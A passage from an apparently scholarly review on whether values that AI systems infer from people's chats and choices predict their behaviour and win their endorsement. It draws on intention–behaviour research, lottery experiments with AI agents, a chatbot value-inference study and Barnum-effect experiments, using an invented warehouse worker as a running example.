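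Other recent work uses similar outcome measures. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested models on posts from Debate.org and Reddit, and found them considerably more accurate when they combined their judgments of several texts by the same user. But inferring a user's existing political alignment is different from predicting whether they will vote. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), which is about inferring young people's mental health from their conversations, notes that researchers still commonly judge predictive models by how closely they match labels or self-reports. Koo and colleagues had months of real messages from their participants, but used the inferred values to help people reflect and left the question of how people might act on them to future work.

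The missing study could be done with existing technology. Ponizovskiy and colleagues suggested linking people's texts to direct records of what they do, such as purchases, location data or attendance at events. At the distribution centre, researchers could compare predictions from the January chat logs with the shifts that workers accepted or refused from February to July. If the true correlation were 0.1, they would need about 780 workers to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual level of significance. For a correlation of 0.2, they would need just under 200. Getting permission would probably be harder, because workers would have to let someone link their private conversations to their employer's records. Those who agreed might well have fewer complaints than those who refused.

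## How far stated preferences and intentions match choices

The woman's own answer about whether she would take the supervisor's post would probably predict her decision better than anything a system could infer from her complaints about shifts and rent. The accuracy of direct answers is therefore a rough ceiling on the accuracy of inferred values, although a perceptive reader might occasionally beat it by noticing something she won't admit. People's stated plans to do a particular thing predict their choices quite well, but their general statements about values are much less predictive.

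### Intentions

An intention is a plan to act, such as applying for a post next month. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, report a 2002 analysis by Sheeran that pooled ten meta-analyses covering 422 studies. People's intentions had an average correlation of 0.53 with what they later did.

If the system's predictions had correlated at 0.53 with the decisions of the 100 workers in the invented example, about 88% of the ten it expected to refuse overtime would have refused, compared with 15% of the others. Its predictions would have been right for about 86% of the workers, compared with 78% if it had predicted that everyone would take the overtime.

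Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, pooled 92 studies of exercise, with 47,548 participants, and found an average correlation of 0.41 between intentions and behavior. Individual results ranged from 0.04 among 252 adults in China to 0.77 among 133 young adolescents in Singapore. With this much variation, the average is not a reliable guide to how well intentions would predict behavior in other settings, such as which shifts warehouse workers take.

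Sheeran and Webb attribute most of the gap between intention and action to people who intend to act and then don't, whom they call "inclined abstainers". Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond the cross‐section* that one meta-analysis found 46% of people who intended to be physically active failed to follow through. If job applications are similar, "I won't apply" predicts behavior more reliably than "I'll apply".

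A correlation between intentions and behaviour doesn't show how much behaviour would change if intentions did, because people often intend to do what they already do. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, collected 47 experiments in which researchers strengthened the intentions of a randomly chosen group. Intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations relative to the comparison group, but behaviour changed by only 0.36. Yang and colleagues cite a proportionally wider gap for exercise, where interventions raised intentions by 0.45 and behaviour by 0.15.

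These experiments matter for the endorsement test. If the woman reads the line in the notes, likes it and resolves to put her daughter first, her intention is new and somebody else prompted it, so a tester should not expect her to act on it as reliably as on a plan she has had for years. Sheeran and Webb conclude that stability over time is the best sign that someone will carry out an intention, so a tester would learn more by asking her again a month later than by asking how certain she feels.

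### Values from a questionnaire

People's answers about their values are a weaker guide to behaviour. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) compared the importance people gave to each Schwartz value with how often they did things that express it. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to behaviour, and hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related. Security, conformity, achievement and benevolence were only marginally related.

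The woman's case involves three of the four weakest values: security, achievement and benevolence. Even a system that could work out from her complaints exactly how she would fill in the questionnaire might predict her behaviour badly.

Bardi and Schwartz suggest that social norms partly hide the influence of values. If teachers and other parents expect mothers to come to school matches, a mother who cares little about benevolence may go anyway, so attendance is weak evidence of how much any mother values benevolence. Pressure from others can also make stated intentions a poorer guide to behaviour. Sheeran and Webb report that intentions based on such pressure predict behaviour less well than intentions based on people's own beliefs about an action.

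Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, start from the common finding that the relationship between values and behaviour is "usually weak to moderate". They estimated the correlation separately at different levels of importance and found it was stronger among people who cared a lot about the value in question. This gives a system some reason to concentrate on the values a person holds most strongly. But the study relied on participants' own reports of their everyday behaviour, so people who like to seem consistent could have strengthened the correlation without acting any differently.

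Values and behaviour can also correlate weakly when values matter a great deal. Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, discuss behaviours that express opposite values in different people. Suppose half the workers who take overtime want to impress the manager, and the other half want to pay for a child's school trip. Across the workforce, taking overtime may correlate with neither achievement nor benevolence, even though everyone who takes it is acting on a value.

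One value can also support both options. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, give the example of someone who values family and has to choose between a promotion and more time with their children. An AI advisor could recommend keeping the time free because being present is a way of caring for children, or taking the promotion because providing money is also a way of caring for them. Park and colleagues showed 121 people advice on eight dilemmas from three AI advisors. When participants chose which advisor to ask, they most often (40% of the time) picked one that argued from the value they had scored higher but recommended the option the researchers had matched to the other value. They were choosing an advisor, so they might not have followed the advice. Still, the result suggests that a ranking of someone's values may not be enough to predict their decision.

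### Answers that cost nothing

Economists find a similar gap between what people say they would pay for something and what they do pay. This gap is called hypothetical bias, and people usually overstate the amount because they don't have to pay it in a survey. For example, a worker might say she would give up £30 a week for guaranteed early shifts, but agree to give up only £20 when her employer offers the swap.

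People may exaggerate more when an answer sounds admirable, which can change how their values rank. If everyone exaggerated everything by half, a researcher could divide the stated amounts by 1.5 and the rankings would stay the same. But suppose another worker says that early shifts, which she wants for her family, are worth £30 a week to her and a training course £25, when she would really give up £15 for the shifts and £20 for the course. Family would rank above advancement by her stated amounts, but the order would reverse by what she would actually pay.

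Researchers sometimes treat stated intentions as if they were actions. *Expressing intentions is not climate action* (Dablander, Lange and colleagues, 2025) criticises a study of nearly 8,000 people that claimed in its title to have motivated action on climate change. The study measured whether participants intended to do things such as share climate information and eat less meat, but not whether they did them. A company could make the same mistake by asking workers whether they would turn down a promotion and reporting their answers as choices.

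### Matching the statement to the act

Part of the difference between intentions and values comes from how specific the statements are. Jekauc and colleagues describe a rule from Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein that a statement and the behaviour used to check it must have the same target, action, context and time. A researcher breaks this rule by asking people whether they intend to exercise regularly over the next six months, then counting their minutes of exercise last week. Jekauc and colleagues suggest asking every day from Monday to Friday whether someone intends to go to Friday's fitness class, then recording whether they go.

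The reworded prediction about the supervisor's post meets this standard, so its accuracy can fairly be compared with that of an intention. The original line in the woman's notes is closer to a questionnaire score, so it will probably match her choices less well. A system that turns the line into a prediction makes it more precise but has to guess the details, such as how much two more late shifts would bother her.

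Obstacles such as forgetting make people's choices match their statements less often, even when the statements are specific. Sheeran and Webb cite an experiment in which 8% of healthy young participants failed to carry out an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24% failed when their attention was divided. Some obstacles are harder to remove. People are more likely to act on intentions that are easy to carry out, and their income and social position also seem to matter. The woman may fully intend to stop taking late shifts but be unable to afford to.

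Habit can override intentions. Ouellette and Wood (1998), in *Habit and intention in everyday life*, distinguish two ways past behaviour carries over into future behaviour. People repeat well-practised behaviour more or less automatically when the setting is constant. When the behaviour is unfamiliar, or the setting is unstable or difficult, they usually decide consciously, guided by their intentions. The overtime she has accepted every week for six years fits the first description, and the supervisor's post fits the second.

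Values inferred from what people say are likely to be most useful for predicting rare and unfamiliar decisions. For weekly overtime, a worker's record of past shifts is a strong baseline, and her complaints and stated plans may add little. If she has never been offered a supervisor's post, however, there is no such record for predicting whether she would accept one.

### One evening and many evenings

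Most of the correlations above compare different people. Workers with stronger intentions tend to act on them more often than workers with weaker ones, but it doesn't follow that a worker is more likely to act in the weeks when her own intention is stronger. Jekauc and colleagues warn against assuming this, since someone may go to the gym out of habit when they hardly want to and miss it when they really meant to go.

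In a study they cite, more than 75% of the variation in daily physical activity was between one person's days, and less than 25% was between people. If overtime varies in the same way, the line in the woman's notes can't account for any of the variation between her days, because it is the same on Monday as on Friday. Even a perfect set of such lines about all the workers would explain less than 25% of the total variation, which means a correlation below 0.5 with what the workers do on a single day.

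Adding up choices over many days helps show whether they match a stated preference, because a cold or a cancelled bus affects only some of those days. Skimina and colleagues argue that someone who values benevolence highly does not behave benevolently on every occasion, but that the value should show in their behaviour over time. Oyserman (2015) argues in *Values, Psychology of* that a value affects a choice only if something brings it to mind, and that several of a person's values may favour different choices in the same situation.

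The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out how reliable a longer test would be, shows how much adding up can help. Suppose researchers record whether each worker accepts overtime in each of several weeks, and that workers' decisions in any two weeks correlate at 0.2. The reliability of a total over *k* weeks, meaning the correlation to expect between two such totals, is:

reliability = (*k* × 0.2) ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.2)

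For 20 weeks, this is 4 ÷ 4.8, or 0.83. Now suppose that a score for how much each worker values family has a correlation of 0.15, ignoring the sign, with a single week's decision. Its correlation with the total rises with the square root of the improvement in reliability:

0.15 × √(0.83 ÷ 0.2) ≈ 0.31

| Weeks added up | Reliability of the total | Correlation with the family score |
|---|---|---|
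| 1 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.33 |

The correlation has doubled because a worker's total over several weeks is a steadier measure of their behaviour than one decision is. The family score is still no better at predicting any single decision. Most of the gain comes in the first few weeks, and the correlation would not rise above 0.34 however many weeks were added.

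A tester who reports a correlation therefore has to say how many acts it covers. An inferred value that correlates at 0.15 with single decisions may be as good a predictor as a questionnaire score that correlates at 0.31 with a 20-week total. The formula also assumes that disturbances are unrelated from week to week, so adding up the weeks will not average out a shortage of money that lasts all year. A total over many evenings also does little to predict her decision about the supervisor's post, which she may get to make only once.

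### Instructions and choices compared

*Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared how well people's words and their choices predict their later choices. The experiment asked American adults to choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, with all prizes and probabilities known. Participants then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose between lotteries on their behalf, and could look back at their own choices while writing. Finally, they chose from 13 new pairs that resembled the first set. Nobody told them that the researchers would use these final choices to score the agents.

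Participants had a reason to take both tasks seriously because the payments were not hypothetical. Their bonus depended on one randomly drawn lottery, which either they or an agent acting for them had chosen. Of the 296 people who finished, Ellis and Huang excluded six whose instructions were uninformative (one wrote only "select A") and 23 who had pasted in text, which left 267.

For each participant, Claude Opus 4.5 predicted the new choices once from the old choices and once from the written instructions. The researchers also tried an agent that knew nothing about the person, an agent with instructions that Claude had written from the person's old choices, and a standard economic model that estimates how much someone dislikes risk. These were the average match rates:

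| Information used | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's own instructions | 71% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The 13 choices | 74% |
| The 13 choices, in a standard risk model | 75% |

The three-point advantage of choices over the person's own instructions is small but unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Out of 13 new lotteries, the agent given the choices got about 9.6 right, compared with 9.2 for the agent given the instructions. Compared with the agent given neither, the instructions added six points and the choices nine, so the instructions helped about two-thirds as much as the choices.

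Two choices were enough to equal the match rate achieved with the written instructions if they came from the harder questions or from those designed to reveal departures from standard theory. Two easy choices raised the match rate only to 68%, still below the rate with the instructions. In the easy questions, one lottery was plainly better or had a much higher average prize, so most people probably chose alike and revealed little about themselves.

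The 73% for AI-written instructions suggests that a written description can convey almost as much about people's preferences as their choices do, but that people have trouble writing one. Participants wrote an average of 239 characters, and the AI wrote 1,546. Participants used words like "highest" and "chance" far more often, while the AI more often wrote about expected value. When Ellis and Huang repeated the exercise with GPT-5.4, its own written descriptions did no better than the participants' (71%).

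Choices had their biggest advantage over instructions with people whose preferences are hard to summarise. Suppose someone prefers a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both probabilities divided by four, so under expected utility theory the person should prefer the $30 option in both. Ellis and Huang counted up to four such departures from the theory per person. Among people with none, choices and instructions predicted about equally well. Each departure lowered the match rate by 4.1 points for instructions and 2.6 points for choices.

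The averages also hide large differences between individuals. Choices predicted better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with ties for the rest. Participants had to decide which of the two to give an agent. Among those without a tie, 56% picked the better predictor, which is not distinguishable from chance (p = 0.133). With about 195 people in this comparison, the true figure could plausibly be from 49% to 63%, so some people may have had a slight sense of which was better. Most gave the agent the one they believed would do at least as well as the other, but they greatly overestimated the difference between the two.

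An assistant that knows both what a person says and what they choose must decide which to follow when the two conflict. Ellis and Huang tested this by giving models a participant's choices and instructions together. When the two implied different predictions, Claude's predictions matched the instructions 67% of the time and GPT's 49%. If this difference extends to values, two assistants that had read the same complaints and shift records might give the woman different advice because their developers had trained them differently.

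### From lotteries to complaints

Ellis and Huang's results probably overstate how well words predict choices elsewhere. Participants saw the prizes and probabilities on the screen, and no lottery involved a daughter, a landlord or a manager who might hold a refusal against them. Participants were also trying to describe how they choose, while the woman was only trying to get through a bad evening.

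Being able to look back at their choices may have helped participants write better instructions. Someone who saw that she had taken the safe option nine times out of 13 could write that she prefers safe options. The 71% therefore measures how well people can put recent choices into words as well as how well they know their preferences. Having half the participants write their instructions before making any choices would separate the two. The woman who complained about missing the match had no list of her past choices in front of her when she did so.

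The choices also had an advantage, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones and participants faced both in the same half-hour session. But a worker's next decision may look nothing like her last 20. An agent given only her overtime record would have to infer whether she wants to supervise other people, and might do worse than an agent given one sentence from her on the subject.

A better language model might not raise these scores much. The standard risk model did as well as Claude using the same choices, and GPT-5.4 gave similar results, which suggests that the 13 choices contained limited information. Some of the remaining 26% may also reflect inconsistency in the participants. Ellis and Huang changed the stakes or the odds in every new question, so their data can't be used to measure how often people would make the same choice if asked the same question twice.

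The design treats the later choice as the correct answer. If someone wrote "never gamble when there's a sure thing" and then gambled in a new lottery, the agent that followed her instructions is marked wrong. She may have discovered that she likes gambling more than she thought, or she may have been tired and clicked too fast. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that it can be unclear what a person truly prefers when their words and choices differ, for example because of the pull of an immediate reward or the wish to look good. They didn't show participants the mismatches and ask whether they stood by the instruction or the choice.

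## Do people recognise their values when these are shown to them?

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) showed people where a model's account of their values differed from their own, which Ellis and Huang did not do. *AI and My Values* is also closer to the woman's case than studies of lotteries are, because the model worked from weeks of casual conversation.

The 20 participants, aged 20 to 29, chatted with a bot called Day, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4. Its instructions were to talk like a good friend, and they didn't mention values. Participants had to complete at least eight five-minute sessions, but on average they talked for 3.3 hours and sent 159 messages over 24 days. They also completed the 57-item Schwartz questionnaire, rating from 1 to 6 how well each short portrait described them. They were told to answer as they were, not as they would like to be, so the ratings were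 meant to show whether they recognised themselves in a portrait rather than whether they approved of it.

The researchers first asked participants whether reading a stranger's private messages would be enough to know that person well. Eight said yes, four said no, and eight said it would reveal part of the person. Each participant later spent about 90 minutes on a video call judging three things the model had produced from their chats.

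The first was an interactive graph of the topics they had discussed, arranged under headings such as work, people and leisure. In the final survey, 18 of the 20 agreed that the graph was accurate. They gave an average of 3.95 out of 5 when asked whether it accurately represented their values.

However, the graph included topics such as "cheap chicken recipes" and "Taylor Swift obsession", and people can confirm that they talked about a subject without saying how much it matters to them. One participant pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, the model's impression of her would be based on only that part of her life. A graph of the woman's chats might include "late shifts", "school match" and "landlord". She would probably call it accurate, but it would not show whether she puts family before advancement.

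The conversations were also mostly positive. The model classed 87.1% of the leisure topics as positive, and even among work topics, 62.5% were positive and 36.1% negative. The study is therefore evidence about values inferred from friendly conversation, and less directly about values inferred from stated concerns.

### Replies that sound like the person

The model then answered five questions as if it were the participant. One was about wealth and another about community and individual freedom. Participants had written the other three, as questions they would use to decide whether to befriend someone, such as "What do you want to do with your life?"

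For each question, participants saw four unlabelled replies and rated how much each was like them, from 1 to 6. The model had written one from their chats, one from their questionnaire scores, one from random values, and one to express the opposite of their views. These were the average ratings:

| Basis of the reply | Wealth | Community | Personal questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
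| The person's questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Opposite views | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

On the personal questions, replies based on the chats scored 2.56 points higher than the deliberately opposite ones. Their lead over the random replies was 1.13 points, less than half as large. The random replies are a better comparison because it is fairly easy to sound more like someone than their opposite does. Some participants gave the random replies middling scores because these replies were pleasant and general enough to suit almost anyone.

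The month of chat added little beyond the questionnaire. Replies based on the 19 questionnaire scores did slightly better on wealth and only 0.21 points worse on the personal questions. With 20 participants, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

The ratings also don't separate a reply's content from its style. Yun and colleagues allowed this because people in their pilot tests naturally judged both at once. Participants in the study made about 30 notable comments on style. One participant recognised her own words, and another said that references to national parks and her fear of heights made a reply feel personal. Such details help people recognise themselves, but a reply can include them and still misjudge what the person values. Giving all four replies the same style and personal facts would have made the ratings a better test of values.

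### Choosing between two charts

Finally, the model used the chats to fill in the Schwartz questionnaire for each participant. Participants then compared a chart of the model's scores with a chart of the scores from their own answers, without knowing which was which. Fifteen of the 20 said the chart from their own answers represented their values better. If everyone had picked at random, a split at least this uneven would have happened about 4% of the time.

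The questionnaire had an advantage because participants had given the answers themselves and might have recognised the pattern. It also had faults. One of the five who preferred the inferred chart found that she had misread some of the questions. Another, who is Korean, said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of the scale, and that she might be more opinionated if she took it again. A third thought the model had done best on questions where his own answer would have been "it depends".

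Participants might well have accepted the inferred chart if they had seen it alone, which supports including rival accounts in an endorsement test.

### How closely the scores agreed

The model's ratings matched participants' own exactly 30.1% of the time, and 63.6% were within one point. To see what these figures mean, imagine that the model and the participant each pick a number from 1 to 6 at random. There are 36 equally likely pairs. In 6 of them the numbers are the same, and in another 10 they differ by one:

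exact match: 6 ÷ 36 = 16.7%

within one point: (6 + 10) ÷ 36 = 44.4%

The model did better than this on both measures. But real answers are not spread evenly over the scale, and chance agreement is higher when the model and the person both favour the same few numbers. If each gave 5 half the time, and 4 and 6 a quarter of the time each, their answers would match exactly 37.5% of the time and be within one point 87.5% of the time, even if the model had no information about the individual.

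Chance agreement can also be lower than 16.7% if the model and the participants tend to use different parts of the scale. This may have happened with conformity to rules, where only 14.3% of ratings matched exactly.

Yun and colleagues therefore also report weighted kappa, which allows for how often each side uses each number. The version they used squares every miss, so being two points out counts four times as much as being one point out. The total is then compared with what would be expected if someone shuffled the model's ratings for that value at random:

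kappa = 1 − (average squared miss ÷ average squared miss after shuffling)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than if the inferred scores were shuffled among participants. Kappa ranged from 0.01 to 0.48 across the 19 values, with an average of about 0.25. On average, then, scores inferred from a participant's own chats had squared errors about a quarter smaller than shuffled scores.

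| Value | Within one point | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Humility | 58.7% | 0.48 |
| Achievement | 79.4% | 0.41 |
| Benevolence (caring) | 76.2% | 0.33 |
| Personal security | 58.7% | 0.31 |
| Power over resources | 49.2% | 0.11 |
| Face (public image) | 50.8% | 0.07 |
| Self-direction of thought | 74.6% | 0.01 |

The percentages can be misleading. For self-direction of thought, almost three-quarters of the ratings were within one point, but the model was hardly better than chance at telling participants apart. This was partly because participants' answers to the questionnaire's three items on this value were barely consistent with each other. Humility had a lower percentage within one point but the highest kappa.

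Agreement was relatively high for the values in the woman's case, with kappas of 0.31 to 0.41. Yun and colleagues suggest that achievement may have been easy to detect because the participants were young and ambitious. It could be harder to detect in someone who asks about promotion only when nobody from home is listening.

Yun and colleagues also report a rank correlation of about 0.58 between the inferred and questionnaire scores, which they call moderate. Some of this correlation may arise because most people rank values in a similar order. Correcting for that shared order removed much of the agreement in Ponizovskiy and colleagues' dictionary study.

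The model's answers were about as consistent as the participants' own. A standard measure of agreement among the three items for each value had a median of 0.78 for the model and 0.72 for the participants. But consistent answers can still be wrong. If the model wrongly infers that the woman doesn't care about promotion because she never mentions it, it will give low ratings to all three achievement items.

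### The mistakes it made

Participants could read the model's reasons for all 57 ratings, and several of the largest misses came from connecting a remark to the wrong value or to none:

| Portrait | What the model relied on | Model's rating | Participant's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a secure and stable country | The subject never came up | 2 | 5 |
| Wants to be wealthy | He had a cheap but good kebab for lunch | 2 | 5 |
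| Wants nobody ever to shame them | She described herself as embarrassed to exist | 6 | 3 |
| Wants power to make people do things | He enjoyed provoking reactions from the chatbot | 5 | 2 |

In the first case, the model treated values the person didn't mention as ones they didn't care about. It had to choose a number from 1 to 6, so unlike the model in Koo and colleagues' study, it could not answer that it had no evidence. The same method would give the woman a low score for health, because she is well and has no reason to bring it up in her chats.

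The model can sometimes match a person's own rating even when the subject never came up in their chats, though. Another participant and the model both rated the same portrait 5. National security had never come up as a topic in his chats either, but the model drew on his interest in strategy games, his reading about AI risk and his plans for law school. He was impressed that it chose 5 rather than 6, because he had also talked about the horrors of nationalism.

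The kebab example shows the opposite problem, where the model had some evidence but inferred too much from it. People eat cheap food because they like it, because they are saving, or because they have no money. If the woman mentioned living on toast since the rent went up, a system reasoning this way could conclude that money doesn't matter to her.

The model mistook private shame for concern about public image. The participant said that she didn't really care what other people thought of her. Another participant complained that the model had interpreted the shame he inflicted on himself as a fear of humiliation. The woman could likewise feel ashamed of missing the match without caring whether the other parents noticed.

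The person who provoked the chatbot said he was curious about how people react and did not want to control them. He thought the explanation sounded like him but the rating was far too high. In other cases too, participants objected to the strength of a rating even when they agreed with its direction. A claim like "family before advancement" can similarly be wrong about which matters more, even if the woman cares about both.

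The model also tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. Yun and colleagues think it probably inherited this tendency from its training data. Developers could correct an error that is similar for everyone by comparing the model's ratings for each value with people's own answers. A newer model might also avoid the mistake about the kebab, but it would learn no more from what people leave unsaid.

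### Whether the explanation changed the answer

The participant who had rated national security 5 agreed with the model's explanation that he didn't think about national security, although this contradicted his own answer. He may have realised that he had exaggerated his concern, or he may have given in to a fluent explanation. Yun and colleagues interpret his response as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine.

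Other participants had better reasons to reconsider. Two discovered that they had misunderstood some questions. A third had rated caring for nature 5, against the model's 2, and thought the difference was fair because she cared about nature but did little to help it. That doesn't make the 2 correct, because the portrait was about how important nature was to her, and she still said that she cared about it a lot.

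If an explanation can change people's answers, their agreement after reading it is weaker evidence than their agreement beforehand. Koo and colleagues avoided this problem by questioning participants before showing them any results. At the distribution centre, a tester could ask the woman to rank her priorities before she reads the line, afterwards, and again a month later. If she changes her mind only after reading it, the tester should find out why before counting the new answer in the system's favour.

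Yun and colleagues recommend showing people the reasons for and against an inference, along with the messages it came from. They distinguish perceived from actual alignment and say that participants' judgments cannot verify whether the model was objectively right. After the study, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values, but this opinion was formed partly from persuasive examples and does not measure the model's accuracy.

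The sample is another reason for caution. The researchers recruited participants through their personal and professional networks, and some may have been reluctant to tell an interviewer that the results were poor. Most were students or recent graduates, and many were moving country or starting a degree or career, so their priorities may have been less settled than an older person's. The researchers also did not check what participants did afterwards, so someone could have accepted an inferred value on the call and later acted against it.

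### Profiles from social media

People found inferred profiles convincing well before current language models existed. In *Can an algorithm know the "real you"?* (2015), Jeffrey Warshaw and colleagues showed people a profile of their personality and values derived from their own social media posts. According to Good Times' *You Are What You Post*, the participants were 18 volunteers from a business in the San Francisco Bay Area, who saw their profiles in an iPad app and then gave interviews.

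People shown personality profiles that an algorithm had drawn from their social media accounts found them "creepily accurate". All but one said they agreed with how the algorithm had captured their personality, according to Metro Silicon Valley's *Social Media*. Yet some had supplied only professional accounts, and others rarely posted. Unless those few posts were unusually revealing, their agreement may have had more to do with how the profiles were worded. Experiments with false feedback can test this.

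Participants also felt unqualified to make significant changes to their profiles because they trusted the algorithm as an expert. This weakens the endorsement test, which relies on people being willing to say no. If the woman thinks the system knows more about her than she does, she may leave the line in the notes unchanged even though it seems slightly wrong to her. Many participants disliked sharing their profiles but felt that refusing would look bad, so their willingness to share was not a sign of approval either.

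*KnowMe and ShareMe* (Gou, Zhou and Yang, 2013), a larger study from IBM, compared people's reactions with their questionnaire scores. Its system estimated personality traits, needs and values by counting words in a person's latest 200 tweets. The 256 participants, all IBM employees, gave an average rating of 3.13 for how well the inferred values matched their view of themselves, on a scale where 1 meant "not at all", 3 "somewhat" and 5 "perfect".

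The estimates for single traits correlated with the questionnaires at only 0.05 to 0.2, so people were willing to say that a profile matched them somewhat even when it had little connection with their own answers. They were less enthusiastic than Warshaw's volunteers, perhaps because doubt is easier to express on a five-point scale than in answer to an interviewer's yes-or-no question.

Gou and colleagues report that the inferred traits were significantly correlated with the questionnaires for more than 80% of participants. They calculated this by ranking participants from the best match to the worst, then adding them to the analysis in that order until the correlation was no longer significant. Leaving out the worst matches makes any method look better, so the 80% does not measure how many people had accurate profiles. When the analysis included everyone, the correlation was not significant.

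### Recognising more than one can list

In all these studies, people may have agreed too readily. But someone can also be right to accept a value that they would never have thought to mention. The business students in the study by Bond and colleagues later ticked more objectives on a printed list than they had written down themselves. Two follow-up experiments and a case from industry test whether the extra objectives really mattered to them.

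The students in the original study ranked the objectives minutes after seeing which they had missed, which may have affected their rankings. In the next experiment, executive MBA students circled their ten most important objectives for choosing a business school and ranked them by email about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which they had written down unaided. Of the 63 who sent back their rankings, 35% had failed to write down the objective they ranked highest, a worse result than in the original study.

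In the last experiment, students were still deciding which summer internship to take. They had a week to think about what they wanted, with a reminder partway through. The 28 who finished ticked 14.8 objectives on average, but only 6.8 of these matched anything they had written. They rated the objectives they had missed 6.8 out of 9 for importance, compared with 7.4 for those they had written.

The researchers also included an objective that nobody had mentioned, being able to mentor other employees. It scored 2.9, so participants were not rating everything highly. A single item is a limited check, however, and participants might still have accepted a more flattering one.

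The case from industry involved Seagate Software, a company formed from about a dozen acquisitions. Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with questions about customers, employees and shareholders, and let them revise their lists. The combined list had 39 specific objectives, and each executive had named 14 of them on average. When the executives saw the combined list, they agreed that it represented what the company wanted. They agreed as a group, though, so some may have kept doubts to themselves.

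People recognise more of their objectives than they list because they have to think of an objective before they can list it, but only have to read it and judge whether it matters to them to recognise it. Bond and colleagues suggest that people form too narrow a picture of a decision and think only of the objectives that picture brings to mind. Laziness is a less likely explanation, because students in the original study who listed fewer objectives did not go on to recognise more.

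If a system had correctly inferred every objective the internship students ticked, only 46% of its inferences (6.8 ÷ 14.8) would have matched their unaided lists, and scoring it against those lists would have counted the rest as mistakes. The woman may never say that she wants a job with some prospects, but recognise it at once when she reads it. The students' objectives were for a single decision, however, and people may find it easier to recall the few values that matter to them everywhere.

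Recognition tests have a limitation too, because people can only recognise values they are shown. If the system shows the woman in the earlier illustration "family" and "money", she may accept both, for an acceptance rate of 100%, even though it left out health, which matters to her as much as family. A tester who wants to know whether the system has found all of her most important values has to include some that it didn't infer.

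In *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) looked for ways to help people list more objectives. They identified two obstacles, not thinking broadly enough about the range of objectives and not thinking deeply enough within it. People listed more objectives, without a drop in quality, when they were given the names of categories or when they were warned that they had missed important objectives and challenged to do better. Before showing the woman any inferred values, a tester could therefore ask what matters to her under headings such as health, work and friends, and tell her that most people leave out something important on their first attempt.

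## Would people also accept a false account of their values?

If 80% of workers accept what a system infers about their values, that is evidence the system understood them only if they would accept an account of a colleague's values less often. A tester can check this by showing workers decoys, which are false or generic accounts, alongside the inferred ones. Psychologists have been giving people false accounts of themselves since the 1940s, and people accept a surprising number of them.

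### Statements that suit almost everyone

*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes a trick Forer played on 39 students in his introductory psychology class. They filled in a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions, and a week later each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from a newsstand astrology book.

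The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, and 34 of the 39 gave it a 4 or 5. On average, they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true.

Two of the statements are about values. Twenty-eight students agreed that security was one of their major goals in life, and 37 agreed that they liked some change and variety and disliked restrictions. At least 26 of the 39 students must have accepted both (28 + 37 − 39), even though Schwartz places security and openness to change on opposite sides of his circle. Their answers were consistent, because neither statement is about which value matters more. Forer argued that almost everyone has almost every trait to some degree, and that people differ in how important each trait is relative to the others. By that reasoning, it is worth showing the woman "family before advancement" but not "family bonds", because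 only the first ranks one value above another.

Dickson and Kelly (1985), in *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment*, reviewed the experiments that followed. People accept a general description more readily if it is favourable, and if the researcher says it was written for them. The status of the person delivering it makes little difference unless the description is unfavourable, when people accept it more readily from someone of high status.

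The line in the woman's notes is both personal and flattering, so she might accept it even if it were wrong.

Dickson and Kelly don't think that accepting such statements makes people gullible. Many of the statements are true, and people usually have nothing to compare them with. However, in a 1984 experiment they describe, students rated generic feedback as more accurate than feedback based on their own personality test results, but less specific to them. Dickson and Kelly warn that praise from clients may encourage clinicians to write vague reports. A company that trained its system on users' approval of its notes could have the same problem.

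The 1984 experiment also suggests that, after asking the woman whether the line is true of her, a tester could ask whether it is equally true of most of her colleagues. People can tell when a description is accurate but not distinctive, though they may do so only when asked directly.

Rating each statement separately also helps. Forer concluded that overall ratings are more misleading than ratings of specific statements. One of his students accepted only 5 of the 13 statements but still gave the questionnaire 4 out of 5 for revealing personality. If a system showed the woman a paragraph about her values, she might accept all of it because of one striking sentence about the missed match.

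### Predictions from an AI

In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) tested whether people believe false predictions more when they seem to come from an AI. The 238 participants completed bogus astrology and personality assessments and played a simulated investment game. They then read made-up predictions about their future investing, supposedly based on AI, astrology or personality psychology. Half received favourable predictions and half received unfavourable ones.

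Participants rated how valid each prediction seemed on a seven-point scale. In the researchers' statistical model, the baseline rating for a favourable AI prediction was 5.10. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower, and personality psychology scored about the same as AI. An unfavourable prediction lowered the rating by 1.19 points, a larger difference than the one between AI and astrology. That would put an unfavourable AI prediction at 3.91, just below the neutral midpoint of 4.

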